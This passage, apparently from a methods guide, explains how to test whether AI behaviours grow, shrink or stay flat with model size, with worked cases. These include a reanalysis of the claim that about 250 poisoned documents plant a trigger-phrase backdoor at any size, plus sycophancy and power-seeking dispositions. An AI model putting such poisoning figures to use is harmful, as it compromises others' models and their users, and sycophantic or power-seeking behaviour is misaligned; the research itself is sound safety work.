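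4. Compare both with the one-sided 5% value of t for three degrees of freedom, which is 2.35. The trend is flat only if both statistics exceed it.

Neither does, so the verdict is undetermined. For the developer's first behaviour, the statistics are 5.6 and −2.0, so the data rule out a slope below −0.2 but not one above 0.2.

Checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer. Here that interval is 0.05 ± 2.35 × 0.110, or −0.21 to 0.31. A 90% interval keeps the risk of a false flat verdict at 5%, because the true slope can't be both above 0.2 and below −0.2, so only one of the two tests can wrongly succeed. Some researchers use the 95% interval for all four verdicts, which is simpler to explain and slightly stricter about flatness.

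### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on how much the rate could rise at the target size before the team would act differently. The team converts that rise to logits and divides it by the number of decades of model size between its largest model and the target.

In the invented example, the 10B model misbehaves 20% of the time. If the developer could accept up to 25% at 100B, the margin is −1.10 − (−1.39) = 0.29 logits per decade. If the target is 1,000B, the same total change is spread over two decades, so the margin falls to 0.14. For a more serious failure, the developer might accept a rise from 1% to only 1.1% over one decade, which gives a margin of 0.10.

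Most readers will understand the margin more easily as a change in rates than as 0.2 logits per decade. A slope of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.22 for every tenfold increase in size, which would raise a rate of 15% at 0.1B to 21% at 10B. Some readers would not call that flat. The limits don't have to be symmetrical. A team that worries only about increases could accept slopes from −0.5 to 0.2 and run the same two tests against those limits.

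Choosing the margin after seeing the interval defeats its purpose, because almost any result counts as flat if the margin is wide enough. Even with a well-chosen margin, a finding that the effect is flat applies only to the model sizes measured.

### What a flat verdict costs

With evenly spaced sizes over two decades and a margin of 0.2, the requirements are:

| Sizes | 90% half-width, in units of scatter per decade | Largest scatter that allows a flat verdict, in logits |
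|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The last column assumes that the estimated slope is exactly zero, which almost never happens, even when the true slope is zero. With five model sizes and a true scatter of 0.13, a team studying a perfectly flat behaviour would correctly conclude that it is flat only about 30% of the time. For an 80% chance, the scatter would have to be about 0.08. When the behaviour's rate is 15%, sampling error alone produces at least that much scatter unless the test has more than 1,200 questions.

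In the earlier error-budget example, the size-level deviation alone was 0.10, so five sizes over two decades of model size could not give an 80% chance of detecting the trend, however many seeds and questions the team used. Ten sizes would allow a scatter of about 0.13, and spreading five sizes over four decades would allow about 0.16. Most studies that report a flat trend from three or four sizes fall far short of these figures.

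### The claim about 250 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues made a prominent claim of a flat trend in AI safety when they concluded that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant across model sizes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents this as a key finding. Anthropic, which helped carry out the study, put it more strongly in a summary: "Model size does not matter for poisoning success."

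The four sizes, from 600M to 13B, span 1.3 decades. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice as much text. They ran each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 24 configurations with three seeds each. To measure the attack, they added the trigger phrase to 300 test prompts and recorded the increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and is very high for gibberish. They counted an increase above 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase ended above 200 at every size.

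Souly and colleagues plotted the average and range of the three seeds and compared the curves across model sizes. They did not set a margin or run an equivalence test, so readers have to work out the interval from the published results.

One way to decide is to compare the attack's strength across model sizes for a fixed number of documents. By Anthropic's description of the charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600M model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the three larger models. Taking 450 for each of the larger models gives an exponent of 0.19 for the effect's growth with model size, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. This result alone doesn't settle whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays flat, and at the upper end of the interval a model ten times larger would show four times the effect. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 in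 all four models and was slightly higher in the two smaller ones. The direction of the trend therefore differs between the two document counts, but every increase is far above 50, so the differences hardly affect whether the attack works.

The claim is more directly about the number of documents needed. The exponent for that number, calculated earlier from the failures with 100 documents and the successes with 250, is between about −0.3 and 0.3. The trend is flat if exponents within 0.3 of zero count as flat, but undetermined if they must be within 0.1.

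Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. If the power law continued to a model 100 times larger than 13B, an exponent of 0.3 would raise the number of documents needed from 250 to about 1,000, compared with 25,000 under proportional growth. An attacker who can place 250 documents can probably place 1,000, so a defender should treat both cases much the same. A researcher trying to explain how models learn backdoors would want a narrower range. Testing 125, 160 and 200 documents as well could narrow the exponent's range to about ±0.08.

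This range treats each success and failure as certain, so it is not a confidence interval. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Such a low rate is unlikely because the measured increases are far from the threshold of 50, but 100 documents might occasionally work, and 250 might occasionally fail.

### A constant count is a falling share

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The number of documents needed scales with model size with an exponent near 0, so the share needed has an exponent near −1. The effect is flat when measured by number and shrinking when measured by share, so a paper has to specify which quantity it reports.

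The poisoned share of the training data fell because larger models saw more clean text. The main comparison therefore changes model size and the amount of data together, and the number of poisoned examples needed could stay constant because two opposing effects cancel out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out. The runs with half and twice the data help to separate these effects, but only at 600M and 2B parameters.

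Their fine-tuning experiments tested the effect of the amount of data separately from model size. Whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. By the same reasoning as before, this puts the exponent for the amount of data between about −0.13 and 0.13. The team also used a program to search for formulas that fit the success rates. The formula chosen for continued pretraining of a Pythia model did not include the amount of data. In the one for fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples needed grew extremely slowly with the amount of data. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Each of these experiments used a single model size, so they can't show whether size matters.

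In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 65M to 1.3B parameters, to favour one company over a rival. They kept the poisoned share of the training data constant, so the amount of poison rose twentyfold with size. Before instruction tuning, the effect was roughly stable across sizes. If only the amount of poison mattered, the effect should have grown, unless it was already close to its maximum. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect at 65M but under 15% at 709M. A trend that is flat before instruction tuning may therefore not be flat in the model people use.

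Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison harms a model's prediction of ordinary text. The harm followed an approximate power law in the poisoned share, and both the exponent and the intercept rose with model size. They did not test backdoors, so these results don't contradict the constant count, but the results are a reason not to extend it to poisoning in general. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the constant count holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

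### Canale's pilot: a comparison with 1

A verdict can use a reference other than zero. Canale asked whether the computing power needed to correct a behaviour grows faster than the model. The reference exponent was 1 and the margin was 0.1, which gives three bands:

- Below 0.9, the correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to size, which Canale calls "scaling helps".
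- Between 0.9 and 1.1, it keeps pace with the budget.
- Above 1.1, it takes a growing share, which Canale calls "alignment debt".

The verdict was undetermined unless the whole interval lay in one band. Compute per training example is proportional to model size, so an exponent of 1 also means that large and small models need the same number of examples.

If the budget grows with the square of model size, as pretraining compute does when data and size rise together, the reference becomes 2 and more behaviours count as getting easier. A reference of zero would test whether the absolute amount of computing power rises.

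Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, to reduce three unwanted behaviours, using the same method at every size. A run succeeded when the rate of unwanted answers fell to a set limit and stayed there at the next check. The limit was 10% for false answers, 5% for stated dispositions such as seeking power, and 55% for sycophantic matches. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also had to fall by no more than two points, so that a run couldn't succeed by damaging the model.

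The fourth risk was a backdoor planted in five instruction-tuned models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters. In one condition the defender knew the trigger and could train against it, and in the other the defender didn't know the trigger. Canale required the results from both conditions to agree before giving a verdict.

| Behaviour | Exponent | Corrected interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
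| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, unknown trigger | Not estimable | – | Undetermined |

Whether scaling helps depends on the reference used for comparison. For every tenfold increase in model size, correcting stated dispositions took about three times as much computing power but about 70% fewer examples. The computing power needed therefore grows when the reference is zero change. For false answers, the interval for the trend includes zero, so it is unclear whether the absolute amount of computing power rises or falls.

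The trend in the effort needed to correct sycophancy remained undetermined after the two extra seeds at 72B, with an exponent of 0.83 and an interval from 0.52 to 1.15. If the reference were 2, both intervals would be well below the margin. Sycophancy itself clearly became more common with model size, as the untrained models matched the user's view 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest.

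The backdoor with a known trigger shows how hard it is to establish a flat trend. Removing it took between 128 and 256 examples at every size, and the exponent of 1.01 is almost exactly the reference. But with five sizes, one seed each and a correction for several tests, the exponent's interval is more than ten times as wide as the band for keeping pace. When the defender didn't know the trigger, training removed the backdoor at only one of the five sizes. The other runs gave only lower bounds, too little to estimate an exponent.

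### How firm the two favourable verdicts are

The result for false answers depends heavily on the fixed target. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, so the largest model was already close to the 10% target. Canale repeated the analysis with a relative target of halving each model's starting rate. The exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. Larger models therefore needed less correction partly because they started with fewer errors. For stated dispositions, whose starting rate changed little with size, the exponent hardly changed and the verdict stayed the same.

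Both verdicts also describe the full range of sizes, not its top, where the local slopes were close to 1.

Canale then repeated both analyses on five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. The code, data and rule stayed the same, and Canale registered in advance what would count as a replication. By that standard both results replicated:

| Behaviour | Exponent in Qwen3 | Corrected interval | Verdict without the smallest model |
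|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.53 | −1.33 to 0.00 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.30 | −0.43 to 0.82 | Undetermined |

The verdict for stated dispositions depends on the 0.6B model, which never reached the target. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85 with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20, which leaves the verdict undetermined. Dropping the MMLU requirement or allowing for the choice of test questions also makes it undetermined. Leaving out the smallest model, allowing for the choice of questions or using a relative target did not change the result for false answers, although a relative target did change it in Qwen2.5.

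Two model families can get the same verdict even if their exponents differ. When Canale compared the families over similar sizes, the difference in exponents was −0.11 for false answers (95% interval −0.81 to 0.58) and −0.13 for stated dispositions (95% interval −0.56 to 0.31). By the four-verdict rule with a margin of 0.1, both differences are undetermined.

The verdicts hold under the pilot's own rule, but Canale's full protocol is stricter. It requires agreement between two ways of measuring the effort, and between a fixed evaluator and one that grows stronger with the model. The pilot used only one measure for each of the three visible behaviours, and only fixed evaluators.

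### Correcting for several tests

A team that tests five behaviours at the 5% level has up to a 23% chance of at least one false finding if the tests are independent and no trend is real. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, as in the search over layers. Five tests then need 99% intervals, which Canale used, and all five contain their true values simultaneously at least 95% of the time.

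With few sizes, this correction is expensive because t rises steeply at high confidence levels:

| Sizes | t for 95% | t for 99% | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.18 | 5.84 | 84% |
| 7 | 2.57 | 4.03 | 57% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 3.36 | 45% |

If the invented example were one of five behaviours, the correction would widen its interval from (0.07, 0.77) to (−0.22, 1.07), and the developer could no longer claim a rise. In Canale's Pythia reanalysis, the correction changed the conclusion for one task by moving the upper limit from 0.78 to 0.93, just past the 0.9 boundary.

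The same correction applies to flat verdicts. With five behaviours, each one-sided test uses the 1% level, which corresponds to a 98% interval. For five model sizes spanning a 100-fold range and a margin of 0.2, the correction lowers the largest scatter that allows a flat verdict from 0.13 to 0.07.

A team doesn't need the correction when its claim requires every test to succeed, because a single failed test blocks the claim. This applies to the two tests for flatness and to a claim that all five behaviours are flat. The team does need the correction for a claim that any one of several results could support, such as "at least one behaviour gets worse with size".

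Testing fewer behaviours is often a better solution. A team can name one or two as primary before it starts, correct only for those, and report the rest as exploratory. Picking the largest slope afterwards to describe the worst behaviour would exaggerate the problem. Canale instead recommends a range from the highest lower limit among the corrected intervals to the highest upper limit. For the three visible behaviours in the pilot, that range is 0.52 to 1.27.

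### What to preregister

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. For a trend across sizes, the plan should state:

- the behaviour, the questions and the measure
- the model family, the sizes and whether size means parameters or compute
- the competence a model needs to be included
- the number of seeds at each size and the rule for choosing training settings
- the scale for the fit, the type of interval and the treatment of zeros and unfinished runs
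- the reference slope, the margin and the reason for it
- the number of primary tests and the correction for them
- when data collection stops, and what will happen if something goes wrong

If a team keeps adding seeds until the interval clears the margin, each extra check makes it more likely to reach a verdict by chance. The team should fix the number of runs in advance, or plan the interim checks and use a stricter confidence level for each.

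A team can try out its method on separate data before preregistering its plan. Canale used separate development questions to choose the method, and registered the plan before scoring any model on the test questions. A team can also use such a trial to estimate the scatter. If the estimate is 0.2 and the team plans to show flatness with five sizes and a margin of 0.2, the result will almost certainly be undetermined. Knowing this early, the team can add sizes, improve the test or make a more modest claim.

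After setting the plan, Canale raised the spending limit twice while the main runs were under way and some results were already known, reran one job that had failed for technical reasons, and later added the two seeds at 72B. The paper lists all these changes, so readers can judge whether any of them favoured a particular verdict.

A registered plan can still contain a poor choice. The fixed 10% target for false answers was registered, and an unregistered check showed how much the verdict depended on it. Teams should run such checks and label them as exploratory. If a check changes the verdict, they can register it as the primary analysis for the next model family. Canale's replication on Qwen3 took only 2.5 GPU-hours, so a second registered study can take very little compute for small models.
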